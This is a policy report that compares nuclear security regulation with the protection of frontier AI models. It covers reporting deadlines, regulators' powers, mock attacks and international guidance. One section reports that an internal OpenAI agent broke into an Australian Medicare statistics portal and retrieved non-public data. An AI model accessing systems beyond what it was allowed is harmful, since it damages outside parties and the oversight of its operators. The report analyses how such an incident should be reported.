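Security culture is the hardest duty to write into a plan, but records of small failures give some evidence of it. American nuclear operators must log many security failures within 24 hours, even when they have already compensated for them. The log includes the cause, any human error and whether an earlier fix has failed. A guard force must even record the loss of more than five rounds of ammunition inside a protected area.

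An AI company could keep a similar log of passwords left in shared code, doors propped open and accounts that still work after their owners have left the company. A long log might mean that security is poor, or that staff admit their mistakes. If a regulator punished every entry, companies would soon report fewer of their mistakes.

A contingency plan settles in advance who may do what during an attack. For AI, the most important decision is who can disconnect a cluster. Disconnecting it may ruin days of training, but if a night-shift engineer has to wake an executive first, the delay may use up the time that the data limit has gained. The plan should let the engineer disconnect the cluster when an agreed warning sign appears.

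The company also needs a plan for responding to a successful theft. Unlike stolen nuclear material, which guards can pursue, a stolen model file cannot be recalled. The company would have to change its passwords and keys, tell the government what the model can do, and warn those the model could harm. If the model is good at finding flaws in software, for example, the makers of that software need time to repair them before the thief uses the model.

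### How soon must an operator report?

US deadlines for reporting nuclear security events depend on how urgent the event is. In the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), *Notification of physical security events* (2023) covers physical attacks, and *Cyber security event notifications* covers computer attacks on nuclear power plants, which are the closer parallel to AI. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set deadlines for AI developers.

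| Rules | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, physical | Attack under way or imminent | 15 minutes |
| | Actual, attempted or threatened theft of material or serious damage | 1 hour |
| | Intruder in a protected area, or a newly found weakness that could defeat the protection plan | 4 hours |
| | Security failure that could let someone in and that the operator has not compensated for in time | 8 hours |
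| Nuclear, cyber | Attack that harmed safety, security or emergency functions | 1 hour |
| | Attack that could have done so, or a suspected attack by an insider | 4 hours |
| | Signs that someone is gathering intelligence or planning an attack | 8 hours |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incident | 72 hours |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

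The longest nuclear reporting deadline in the table is a third as long as the shortest AI one. The difference in what must be reported matters even more. A nuclear operator has to report an attempted theft, while under SB 53 the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A foreign intelligence service could therefore copy a model and quietly use it for research without the developer ever having to report the theft.

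Longer reporting deadlines can be justified because a strange entry in a computer log may take days to understand, while an intruder in a plutonium store is easy to recognise. The nuclear rules deal with this by separating the alert from the explanation. The operator phones the regulator at once, sends a written report with the root cause within 60 days, and can retract the alert if it turns out to be wrong. An operator under attack may also call the police before the regulator.

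### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

OpenAI's handling of a break-in at an Australian government website shows what can happen without such a rule. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament in November 2026. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. It retrieved public and non-public data, although OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records.

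OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past test and training runs. On 10 September the company emailed a public tip-off mailbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts the 84 days from 18 June, the date of the break-in in the United States. The agency checked the mailbox once a day and took almost 36 hours to notice the message. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

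According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". That justifies taking time over a full report, but not over a first warning. Under a four-hour rule like the nuclear one, OpenAI would have had to phone in a warning on the day it discovered the break-in, at least 29 days before it sent the email, and could have corrected the details later.

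A faster call would have removed only about a third of the delay. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident, and a reporting deadline that starts at discovery wouldn't shorten that time. Such a deadline may even reward a company for not looking, although OpenAI did look and found the break-in itself. An AI rule would need to set a maximum interval for reviewing what agents have done, so that a company can't avoid its reporting duty by leaving the logs unread.

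The nuclear rules would also have to be broadened to cover an attack by the operator's own system on someone else. An AI company should have to alert both the regulator and the victim, and someone has to be there to answer. The NRC has an operations centre that takes emergency calls, which is a better way to receive these alerts than an inbox that also gets hoaxes.

On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend. Tom's Hardware reports that cases affecting outsiders go on a "Slow Track", partly for security reasons. Delaying public disclosure can be sensible because it gives the victim time to fix the flaw before others exploit it, but that does not justify a delay in telling the victim privately.

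### The national security case

A company can report quickly only if its staff can tell which events it must report. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a test for this, based on documents the company writes in advance. The proposal draws on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Ortega argues that the worst events in each of these fields could kill thousands of people within months.

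Before releasing a frontier system, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system does not pose an unacceptable threat, with evidence for each claim. A developer might claim, for example, that its system cannot help a programmer with no security training to attack a power grid, and support this with a trial in which such people did no better with the system than without it. Any event that weakens a claim would count as an incident. If the developer later found someone with no security training using the system to attack an electricity substation, it would have to report this even if the attack failed.

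Ortega contrasts this with the OECD's definition of a serious AI hazard, which covers events that "could plausibly lead to" certain harms. An engineer on duty at night may not know what could plausibly happen to a water treatment plant, but can check an event against a written claim.

The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident. The agency would coordinate any emergency response and could then investigate the cause, with access to the model and the relevant documents. It could also order every relevant developer to fix the weakness. In Ortega's hypothetical example, a developer takes six hours to report that a customer has used its system to write deceptive emails to staff at an electricity company. Twenty days later, the agency starts investigating, finds the trick that defeated the system's filters, and makes other developers test for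 it.

The definition gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible, because a case with fewer claims produces fewer incidents. Ortega suggests the agency could review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as a claim that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Broad claims cover more events, but they bring back some of the vagueness the test was supposed to remove. The proposal does not specify how much evidence it takes to weaken a claim.

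Ortega's main nuclear examples concern safety, not security. In one, a power plant had to notify the NRC in 2024 because a secondary containment structure had not worked for eight hours, although there was no sign of an accident. Reporting near misses works equally well for security, but the proposal covers only systems that the developer has released to the public. It would not have covered the Medicare break-in, which involved an internal agent, or the theft of an unreleased model. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write cases for internal use as well. Such a case could include the claim that nobody outside the company has a copy of the weights, and any sign of a successful theft would then be an incident.

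### When another company runs the data centre

All these duties assume that one company is in charge, but many developers train and run their models in data centres that belong to someone else. The developer chooses the model and decides who can log in. The data-centre company employs the guards and technicians and controls the cables, power and cooling. A third company supplies the chips and may not publish their design.

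IAPS counts weaknesses that no single supplier is clearly responsible for among the most urgent to fix. For example, an attacker may be able to work out an encryption key by measuring the power a chip uses. The chip maker could design the chip to leak less, the data-centre company could keep strangers away from the racks, and the developer could change its keys more often, but each may reasonably think the problem is another's responsibility.

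A nuclear power company can hire a security firm, but as the licence holder it still answers to the regulator for the firm's failures. Under the same rule, an AI developer would be responsible for security throughout its supply chain, and it could refuse to use a data centre that fell short. However, a small developer has little power over a giant cloud company, and a cloud company with ten such customers might face ten separate inspections of the same site.

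Two licences would fit the industry better, one holding the data-centre company responsible for the building and the other holding the developer responsible for the model. Under the security standard IAPS proposes for AI data centres, a data-centre company could prove its protection once instead of separately to each customer. To prevent gaps between the licences, a regulator could adapt the nuclear treaty's handover rule for international shipments, so that the developer keeps every duty the data-centre company has not accepted in writing.

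Reporting would need its own rule. If a technician finds an unknown device plugged into a rack, the data-centre company may not know which model was running there, and the developer may not know that the device exists. The reporting deadline should start for both companies when either discovers the problem, and the company that discovers it should have to tell the other at once.

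## What powers would a security regulator for AI need?

A security plan only helps if the company follows it. Nuclear law therefore gives a public regulator the right to inspect the company and order changes. In the United States, that regulator is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). No government has an equivalent for AI security, although the European Union and some American states have adopted parts of one.

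### What the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does

The NRC's strongest power is licensing. Nobody may run a commercial reactor without a licence, and an applicant must show in a security plan how the plant will withstand the design basis threat (DBT). Once the NRC approves the plan, following it becomes a condition of the licence, so a company that leaves a required guard post empty breaks the law even if no attack occurs.

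Resident inspectors, who are NRC employees based at the plant, monitor its daily security as well as its safety. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices visit to examine areas such as access control and guard training more closely. An inspector who spends years at one plant may come to share its staff's views, so the NRC has traditionally limited residents to seven years at a site. Even so, the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) investigated inconsistent guidance on residents' postings and objectivity.

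Inspectors grade most findings at power plants by colour. Green means very low significance, and the company only has to correct the problem. White, yellow and red findings can lead to further inspections and, at worst, an order to shut the plant down. The NRC can also issue notices of violation, impose fines, and modify, suspend or revoke a licence.

The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* for 2025 records 162 security inspections and 64 findings, two of them serious enough for stronger enforcement. Cybersecurity accounted for 41 of the 61 findings at power plants, but only 26 of the 285 inspection procedures completed there. The NRC began its routine cybersecurity inspections in 2022 and expects the number of findings to fall as companies' programmes mature. An AI regulator would spend most of its time on cybersecurity, where even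 the NRC has only a few years of practice.

An AI regulator would also need powers beyond suspension. When a reactor shuts down, the fuel stays on site and still has to be guarded. If the regulator ordered a company to stop training, the weights would likewise stay on the company's machines, and it might have less money coming in to protect them. The regulator should therefore be able to order the company to delete spare copies, cut the number of people with access, or hand the weights to another operator.

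### Mock attacks

Every three years, the NRC tests each plant with force-on-force exercises, in which mock attackers with the characteristics described in the DBT attack the site. Inspectors first walk around the plant and use a model of it to talk through possible attacks. Active-duty members of the US Special Operations Command help them write scenarios aimed at the plant's weak points. The mock attackers then use simulated weapons and explosives to try to reach enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or spent fuel. One group of guards defends the plant in the exercise while another keeps protecting it against real attackers.

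In 2025 the NRC ran 33 exercises at 17 power plants and one fuel factory. It judged 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective. From 2018 to 2025 it recorded eight ineffective exercises, never more than two in a year.

These numbers are too small to show whether security is getting better or worse. Suppose there were 33 exercises every year, each with a 3 per cent chance of failure. By chance alone, about 37 per cent of years would have no failures and about 26 per cent would have two or more. If the true failure rate doubled, it might take several years for anyone to notice.

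A high success rate also needs careful reading, because the plant knows that the exercise is coming and the mock attackers aren't allowed to exceed the DBT. Every ineffective exercise since 2018 led only to a green finding, which seems lenient when the plant failed to show that its defence worked. There may be good reasons for the grade, but the NRC withholds the details so that real attackers can't use them.

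In the equivalent test for AI, a government team would try to get a dummy model file out of the company, and it could do so without warning. If a few senior people know about the test and can stop it, the main risk is wasted staff time, whereas a surprise raid on a nuclear plant might get someone shot. The team could also attack every month instead of every three years, so a regulator could collect far more results on AI companies than the NRC does on power plants.

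### The break-in at Y-12

The best-known failure of American nuclear security happened at a site outside the NRC's control. On 28 July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee. They reached a building that cost about $549 million and held much of the country's weapons-grade uranium. They painted slogans on its outer wall and hammered at it before a guard arrived.

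Y-12 belongs to the Energy Department, which pays contractors to run it. The department's inspector general found that guards had grown used to false alarms and that a camera covering the area had been broken for months. The fence sensors detected the activists, but the response failed because nobody treated the alarm as real in time.

The break-in shows how an expensive site can fail when oversight is weak, though it is little evidence of how well the NRC does its job. Federal officials at Y-12 had largely left the management of security to the contractors, and the department that owned the uranium also set the rules for protecting it and checked whether they were followed. An AI company that pays for excellent monitoring tools and then ignores their warnings would have the same problem. A regulator would find this problem sooner by setting off an alarm and timing the response than by reading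 a list of the tools.

### Fewer inspections, and a dispute over independence

In April 2026, the NRC's commissioners approved changes that would roughly halve the resources used for security inspections, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026). Nuclear companies benefit directly because industry fees fund most of the agency's budget. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) puts the corresponding cut in resources for safety inspections at about 38 per cent.

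The NRC will replace eight of its 11 security inspection procedures with two new ones. It will also inspect cybersecurity every three years instead of every two, despite the number of faults it finds there. After the current cycle ends in 2028, companies will run the mock attacks and the NRC will observe. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the staff proposal would cut the annual inspection hours for these exercises from 287 to between 149 and 170. The NRC will also stop labelling exercises "effective" or "ineffective".

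Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told Nuclear News that companies know their plants best and will make the scenarios more realistic. The NRC will still choose the target. Groom also expects both sides to learn more once they no longer worry about who won. He has a point, since a company that fears a bad grade may argue about the score instead of fixing a weak door. But a company that helps plan the attack may steer it away from that door. Without the labels, the public loses the one result it could follow from year to year. A safety advocate quoted in Oil & Gas 360's *US nuclear power regulator phases out agency-led commando drills at plants* called the change a failure of the government's responsibility to protect Americans from attacks on the plants.

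Critics also doubt whether the NRC still makes such decisions freely. In Executive Order 14300 of 23 May 2025, President Trump directed the agency to revise its oversight of reactors to "reduce unnecessary burdens". In June 2025 he dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said the president had given no cause. The White House replied that the president may remove people within his own executive branch. Commissioners serve fixed terms so that they can make unpopular decisions, and the dismissal gave the others a reason to hesitate before making them.

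Like the president, Congress wanted change, and the ADVANCE Act, which it passed in 2024 with support from both parties, also called for more efficient inspections. The commissioners could also point to the plants' record. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* says that 90 of 95 reactors reached the highest performance category for 2025. The cuts alone therefore don't prove that the White House dictated the outcome. A good record could mean that plants need fewer inspections or that the inspections are working.

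The NRC's staff proposed two mock attacks per inspection, but the commissioners chose one. Their *Staff Requirements* (2026) describes one as current practice, although the agency's report for 2025 counts two. The commissioners also told staff to adjust oversight promptly if performance declines significantly, but with fewer inspections a decline will take longer to spot. In June the agency rewrote its description of the resident inspector programme to reflect staffing changes at the plants, according to the NRC's *Change Notice 26-024* (2026).

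### RAND's comparison of American regimes

Mitch and colleagues say they compared seven regimes, but they list eight: nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health records, payment cards, cloud services for the government, classified information, and sensitive defence information held by contractors. They chose cases that differed in who was in charge, what needed protection and whether companies had to take part. Between January and March 2025, they also interviewed 17 people from the federal government, the AI industry and cybersecurity about where AI companies most needed help.

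The researchers found four elements in all the regimes, and regimes with a weak element tended to have more gaps in security.

| Element | What it involves | An example of weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional capacity | Legal authority, money and expert staff | The health department's investigative staff fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023, while data breaches and complaints rose |
| Security requirements | Rules about measures, results or both | The government left its cybersecurity guidance for chemical sites unchanged for more than a decade |
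| Verification | Inspections, audits, reports and automatic scans | Defence contractors vouched for their own security, but auditors in 2019 found some without basic protections |
| Enforcement | Fines, loss of a licence or contract, and bad publicity | The electricity industry's standards body could not compel companies, and some did not fully follow its standards |

The evidence is strongest for the power to verify companies' security. Health companies at first assessed themselves, and when the government began to audit a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. The companies had no obvious wish to lose data, but people tend to overrate their own security, especially when an honest answer would cost them money.

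Regulators use their harshest penalties sparingly. Most first give a company time to correct a fault, and their auditors often act as advisers. Mitch and colleagues add that a regulator should match its demands to each company's risk and means, and consult companies about the rules. Small firms suffer most when regulators get this wrong, and some have given up defence work because they couldn't afford to comply.

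The study concentrated on the United States, and few current employees of AI companies took part. Some federal experts were also reluctant to be interviewed during the change of administration in early 2025. Politics shaped each regime, so some features may reflect old bargains rather than good design. The researchers had too little data on security results to rank the regimes, so their examples of failure come largely from official audits, which are meant to find faults. These examples show more clearly how oversight fails than how much theft or sabotage it prevents.

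### RAND's four options for AI

Mitch and colleagues used these cases to develop three regimes for AI and a fourth option that relies on voluntary cooperation. The ratings are their judgements.

| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-AI: compulsory standards under a new law | High | High | High |
| SecureAI: authorisation to supply federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
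| FASSO: certification by an industry consortium | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

SAFE-AI is the closest to nuclear regulation. It proposes that Congress turn the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small federal body that tests models with developers' consent, into a regulator within the Commerce Department. The regulator would assign developers to compute tiers, approve their security plans, and then send inspectors to interview staff and check whether the companies follow those plans. Hacking teams from the National Security Agency or the government's cybersecurity agency would test some companies' defences. Developers would also submit scans of their networks and quarterly risk reports, and employees could report violations in confidence.

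A company that failed an audit would first get a corrective action plan, with perhaps 30 days to fix a critical fault and 90 days for a moderate one. It would discuss its progress with the regulator every month. If it still did not comply, the regulator could fine it, publish the failure or halt training and deployment.

| Violation | Example | Illustrative fine |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Late incident report | $100,000 to $500,000 |
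| Significant | Repeated failure to put core controls in place | $500,000 to $10 million |
| Critical | Systemic failure or wilful negligence | From $10 million, plus perhaps $5 million a day |

The penalties in the middle row may be too weak. If a company could save $50 million a year by leaving out a security measure, a single fine of $10 million would not deter it. The daily fine works better, because fines would total $50 million after eight days. But the study also suggests a cap on fines, for example 2 per cent of annual revenue. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the cap would be $400 million, and the total would reach it after 78 days. After that, only the power to halt the work would put more pressure on the company.

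SecureAI could start sooner, because the White House could create it by changing federal purchasing rules. Accredited private assessors would test a developer's security, and approval might last two years. A developer could avoid the scheme by selling only to private customers. A more immediate problem is that the top tier would require the equivalent of SL5 for models that handle secret intelligence or inform military decisions, and RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Applied literally, the rule would have excluded every model from that work.

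FASSO would be a consortium of AI developers and security experts. Government officials would attend but not vote. Members would write the standards, submit to outside audits and appear in a public register. The consortium could suspend a member's certificate or announce that the member had broken the rules, but it could not stop a company from leaving.

Under the fourth option, the government would share intelligence, test companies' defences on request, help to vet staff and develop technical standards. The standards would be useful under any of the regimes. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 measures from RAND's levels SL2 to SL4 with existing standards and found that no detailed standard covered several of them, including ways of monitoring who interacts with the weights, so an inspector would have little to check those measures against.

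### The case for industry-led oversight

AI companies employ many of the people who understand how frontier models run and which security measures would slow the work down. Companies can revise a standard quickly, whereas the government's guidance for chemical sites went out of date. Mitch and colleagues also argue that companies may take their own rules more seriously than federal rules, which can tempt them to treat compliance as a formality. A group that knows the technology may also find cheap measures that stop more attacks than expensive ones.

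The small number of frontier developers also helps. More than a million organisations fall under the American health privacy rules, while the heads of the leading AI companies could all meet in one room. However, each company also has more power over the consortium. If one of six members left because the standard was too strict, it would probably be the one that most needed the standard.

American nuclear companies also have their own overseer, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they founded after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. It sends experienced staff from one company to review another's plant, and insurers take its ratings into account. Its record is weak evidence for relying on industry oversight alone, because it deals mainly with safety and works alongside a regulator that can shut a plant down.

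The US electricity industry offers a more useful example because it tried voluntary rules first. An industry council set reliability standards after a blackout in 1965 cut off more than 30 million people, but some companies did not follow them fully. After a larger blackout in 2003, Congress made reliability standards compulsory. The industry still drafts them, and a federal commission approves and enforces them. In 2019, government auditors found that the cybersecurity standards did not fully cover the practices recommended by a leading standards organisation. An industry that drafts its own rules has an interest in keeping costs low, so it still needs a regulator willing to reject inadequate drafts.

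A similar division could suit AI. Developers would propose detailed standards, and a public body could reject them, test the results and fine companies that ignored the standards. The public body would also decide which attacks companies must be able to stop, such as OC4 operations. If the industry made that decision itself, it could meet its own standard and still be an easy target for a foreign intelligence service.

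### Powers over AI developers today

The European Union has gone furthest in giving a regulator such powers. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and ask for access to source code. The European Commission, which the office is part of, can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a company that refuses. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

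These powers mainly concern models on the market. A developer does not need approval for its security before it starts training, and a recall withdraws a model from customers but leaves the copies on the developer's own machines.

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls it the first American law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Each developer must publish a framework covering cybersecurity and the risks of using models internally, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. It must also send the state's emergency management agency regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and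 Transparency Standards* (2026).

The audits partly fill the gap in the EU's powers, because internal use begins before release. But the audit and framework duties do not begin until 1 January 2028, a year after the law's rules on whistleblowers and disclosure to the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer also writes its own framework. If it promises little, an auditor may find that it has kept every promise even though its security is poor. A nuclear operator also writes its own plan, but the NRC can refuse to approve it.

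California has focused on the people and organisations that assess AI systems. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 establishes how outside organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and that AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, argues in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that California has to act because Washington can't or won't. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that AI safety groups supported an earlier version of SB 813 and technology trade associations opposed it.

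Rules for auditors matter because a bad audit can be worse than none. Independent researchers found that some of the scanning tools used to certify companies that handle payment cards missed known weaknesses. Companies with serious security faults therefore received certificates, which gave their customers reason to trust them more.

President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, according to NDTV Profit. A company that broke it would be embarrassed and might anger the president, but it would not be fined under the accord itself.

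Embedded evaluators are the nearest thing AI has to resident inspectors. The news agency ANI reported that in September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside it, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. These evaluators could notice what an annual audit would miss, such as a team that skips a security check whenever a deadline approaches. But they would be there at the company's invitation, which it could withdraw, and would not have a resident inspector's right to enter. The two jobs also require different skills, so someone who can judge whether a model could help design a virus may not notice that a contractor's badge opens the server room.

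| Arrangement | Who checks the developer | Legally binding? | Must anyone approve security before training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The AI Office or experts it appoints | Yes | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent auditors, from 2028 | Yes | No |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Outside assessors and registered auditors | Yes, with rules for the checkers | No |
| White House Accord | An external auditor | No | No |
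| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders working inside the company | No, a company pledge | No |

The last column shows the biggest difference from nuclear regulation. All these arrangements let a developer start a large training run first and answer questions about its security later. A regulator with the NRC's licensing power could refuse permission until the protection was ready. That power would also do the most harm if misused, because a slow regulator could hold up a well-protected company for months. A fixed deadline for decisions would limit the damage, provided that applications were not approved automatically when the regulator missed it.

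### Where the regulator sits and who works there

Until the mid-1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress split the two jobs in 1974 and created the NRC to regulate. SAFE-AI would partly reverse that separation by placing its regulator in the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is to help American business grow. Five board members appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate would make the major decisions. This gives some protection, but Hanson's dismissal suggests it may not be enough. The EU's AI Office has a similar conflict because it is part of the European Commission, which also funds and promotes European AI.

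A separate agency with its own income would be better able to resist pressure. Fees on developers could pay for it, as fees on nuclear licensees pay for most of the NRC's work. But there are so few developers that one company might provide a fifth of the budget, so the law should set the fees in advance and prevent a company from withholding them during a dispute.

Funding alone won't give a regulator the inspectors it needs. The NRC borrows soldiers to plan its mock attacks and relies on contractors for help with cybersecurity inspections. In April 2026, its commissioners told staff to assess whether the agency could do the contractors' work itself by 2029 and to identify the gaps in its expertise. An AI regulator would hire from a smaller pool and compete with companies that pay far more than a government can. It could borrow hackers from the intelligence agencies for its tests, but it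 would need permanent staff to read security plans and judge whether a company had fixed a fault.

Those staff would handle documents that a foreign intelligence service would want. Under SAFE-AI, the regulator would hold security plans, network scans and test results from every covered developer, so one break-in could reveal the weak points of the whole industry. The NRC withholds the details of its more serious security findings from the public, and an AI regulator would have to do the same. Its inspectors could also read the most sensitive documents at the company's site and take away only their own conclusions.

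## Could international guidance work for AI as it does for nuclear security?

A national regulator can inspect only the sites on its own territory. If a developer trains a model in the United States and runs copies of it in Europe and the Gulf, a thief can target the copy in the country with the weakest protection. Nuclear material poses the same problem, since plutonium stolen in one country could be used to build a bomb in another. Governments have dealt with this while keeping control of their own security. They accept broad duties under a treaty, write detailed advice together at the IAEA, and may invite foreign experts to review how well they follow that advice.

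### How the Convention developed

In the early 1970s, according to Nilsson, each state still decided for itself how to protect its nuclear material. International shipments were the obvious weak point because they pass through several countries. States agreed on rules for shipments first and took another 26 years to agree on common duties to protect material within their own borders.

| Date | Step | Reason |
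|---|---|---|
| 30 May 1975 | Parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, call for more concrete protection measures | Concern about material in use, storage and transport |
| 1977 | An IAEA advisory group recommends a convention | Need for cooperation, especially on international shipments |
| 26 October 1979 | States adopt the Convention, which enters into force on 8 February 1987 | The advisory group's recommendation |
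| 1999 | Parties begin work on strengthening the Convention | They recognise that it sets no duties for protecting material in domestic use, storage and transport |
| 8 July 2005 | Parties adopt the Amendment | The same gap, and greater fear of terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001 |
| 8 May 2016 | The Amendment enters into force | Two-thirds of the parties have joined it |

The last step took ten years and ten months. Two-thirds of the Convention's parties had to accept the Amendment, and the number required rose during the wait as more states joined the Convention. By 2016 it had 152 parties, so 102 had to accept. World Nuclear News' *Amendment to key security agreement enters into force* (2016) reports that Nicaragua became the 102nd on 8 April.

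Pressure from national leaders helped. Between 2010 and 2016, presidents and prime ministers met at four Nuclear Security Summits, where they were expected to announce what their countries had done. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reports that the number of adherents more than tripled during this period.

Governments can move much faster after a disaster. They adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents on 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion at Chernobyl, and it took effect a month later. It needed only three states to join before it entered into force, far fewer than the Amendment required. If governments adopted an AI security treaty in July 2027 and it took as long as the Amendment, it would enter into force in May 2038. To avoid that delay, drafters could let the treaty bind a few states with frontier developers as soon as they joined.

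### Advice in four tiers

The Amendment's twelve principles are too general for an operator to know what to build. Most of the detail comes from the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Series*, a four-tier collection of guidance that the agency started in 2006.

| Tier | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentals | Set the objective and essential elements of a state's security regime | The 2013 text on the duties of states, regulators and operators |
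| Recommendations | Set out the measures a state should take | Revision 5, with its category table |
| Implementing guides | Explain how to carry out the recommendations | The 2021 guide to writing a design basis threat (DBT) |
| Technical guidance | Describes particular methods in detail | *Computer Security Techniques for Nuclear Facilities* (2021) |

A new regulator can start with the fundamentals and work down to the technical documents as it needs them. The tiers also let the IAEA update advice on computer attacks without revisiting who is responsible for security.

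A committee open to all member states reviews and approves the texts, which makes them widely acceptable but slow to change. WNTI, an industry body for nuclear transport, says in its *Chair's report* (2025) that the June 2025 meeting drew 74 participants from 49 countries and five international organisations. Revision 5 dates from 2011, and consultants were still meeting to revise it in spring 2025, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025). AI guidance could not wait that long, because the compute needed for a given level of performance would fall about six-million-fold in 15 years if it kept halving every eight months.

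### Reviews by invitation

A state can ask the IAEA to send a team of foreign experts to review its nuclear security. The IAEA created this service, the International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS), in 1995. The team compares the state's practice with treaties and IAEA guidance, then gives advice. The first missions went to Bulgaria and Slovenia in 1996. By the 100th mission, to Zambia, teams had reviewed security in 60 countries, according to the IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service*.

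The state decides whether to invite a team and can choose which parts of its system the team will examine. The IAEA announces missions to the press but respects confidentiality agreements about what the team saw. Under Article 6 of the Convention (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026), no party has to provide information that would jeopardise its own security or the protection of nuclear material.

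These limits make it easier for a government to admit a weakness, because the visitors cannot punish it and will not tell its enemies. But they also let a government with something to hide avoid inviting anyone. The IAEA completed only five IPPAS missions in the year to June 2025. The number of missions shows that many governments find the service useful, but it provides little information about security in countries that have never asked for one.

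Safeguards inspectors do not depend on such invitations, because the IAEA's agreements with states give them a right of access.

### From advice to obligation

IAEA guidance can become binding in two main ways. The simpler is through national law. A government can copy a recommendation into its regulations, or a regulator can make it a condition of an operator's licence. An operator that ignores the recommendation then breaks domestic law, even if the recommendation isn't binding internationally.

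The other way is through trade. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their conditions for nuclear exports, uses the Convention's categories in its guidelines. Members expect buyers to protect what they buy, and enforce this through their own export laws. Under the NRC's export rules, for example, protection in the buyer's country must be at least comparable to that recommended in Revision 5.

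Suppose a country without any nuclear industry wants to buy fuel for a research reactor. The supplier's government asks how the buyer will protect the fuel and refuses an export licence until the buyer's plans meet Revision 5 of the IAEA's security recommendations. The buyer's parliament passes a law, its new regulator writes the relevant measures into the reactor's licence, and the operator installs them. The IAEA's recommendations are not binding, but the buyer had to follow them to get the fuel.

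The UN Security Council can also impose duties on every state at once. Its Resolution 1540 of 2004 requires all states to maintain effective physical protection for material related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A similar resolution on AI would need the consent of the United States and China, which both have a veto.

Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to reactor fuel. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has between six and 59 manufacturers. A government could therefore require a foreign data centre to meet a certain security level before it receives the chips. Chips go out of date within a few years, so a buyer who breaks that requirement can lose access to the next generation.

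In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that linked some large chip exports to security standards at the receiving data centres, but a new administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule. A supplier's conditions can end whenever its government changes policy, and such conditions don't constrain a country that makes its own chips.

### What proposals for an "IAEA for AI" borrow

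In 2023, OpenAI proposed an international agency for the most powerful AI, modelled on the IAEA. Quartz reported that the agency would concentrate on threats to humanity's survival and leave individual countries to decide matters such as what an AI may say. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, supported the idea of an AI watchdog soon afterwards.

Most of the debate since then has been about inspection. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, describes the IAEA's role in terms of safeguards, then questions whether the model fits AI. A Lawfare article likewise describes the IAEA as an agency that sets standards and inspects countries for compliance with the NPT. Both barely mention the IAEA's guidance on theft and sabotage.

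Belfield has one of the most detailed proposals. An International AI Agency would develop in five phases:

1. National AI safety institutes test the most advanced models.
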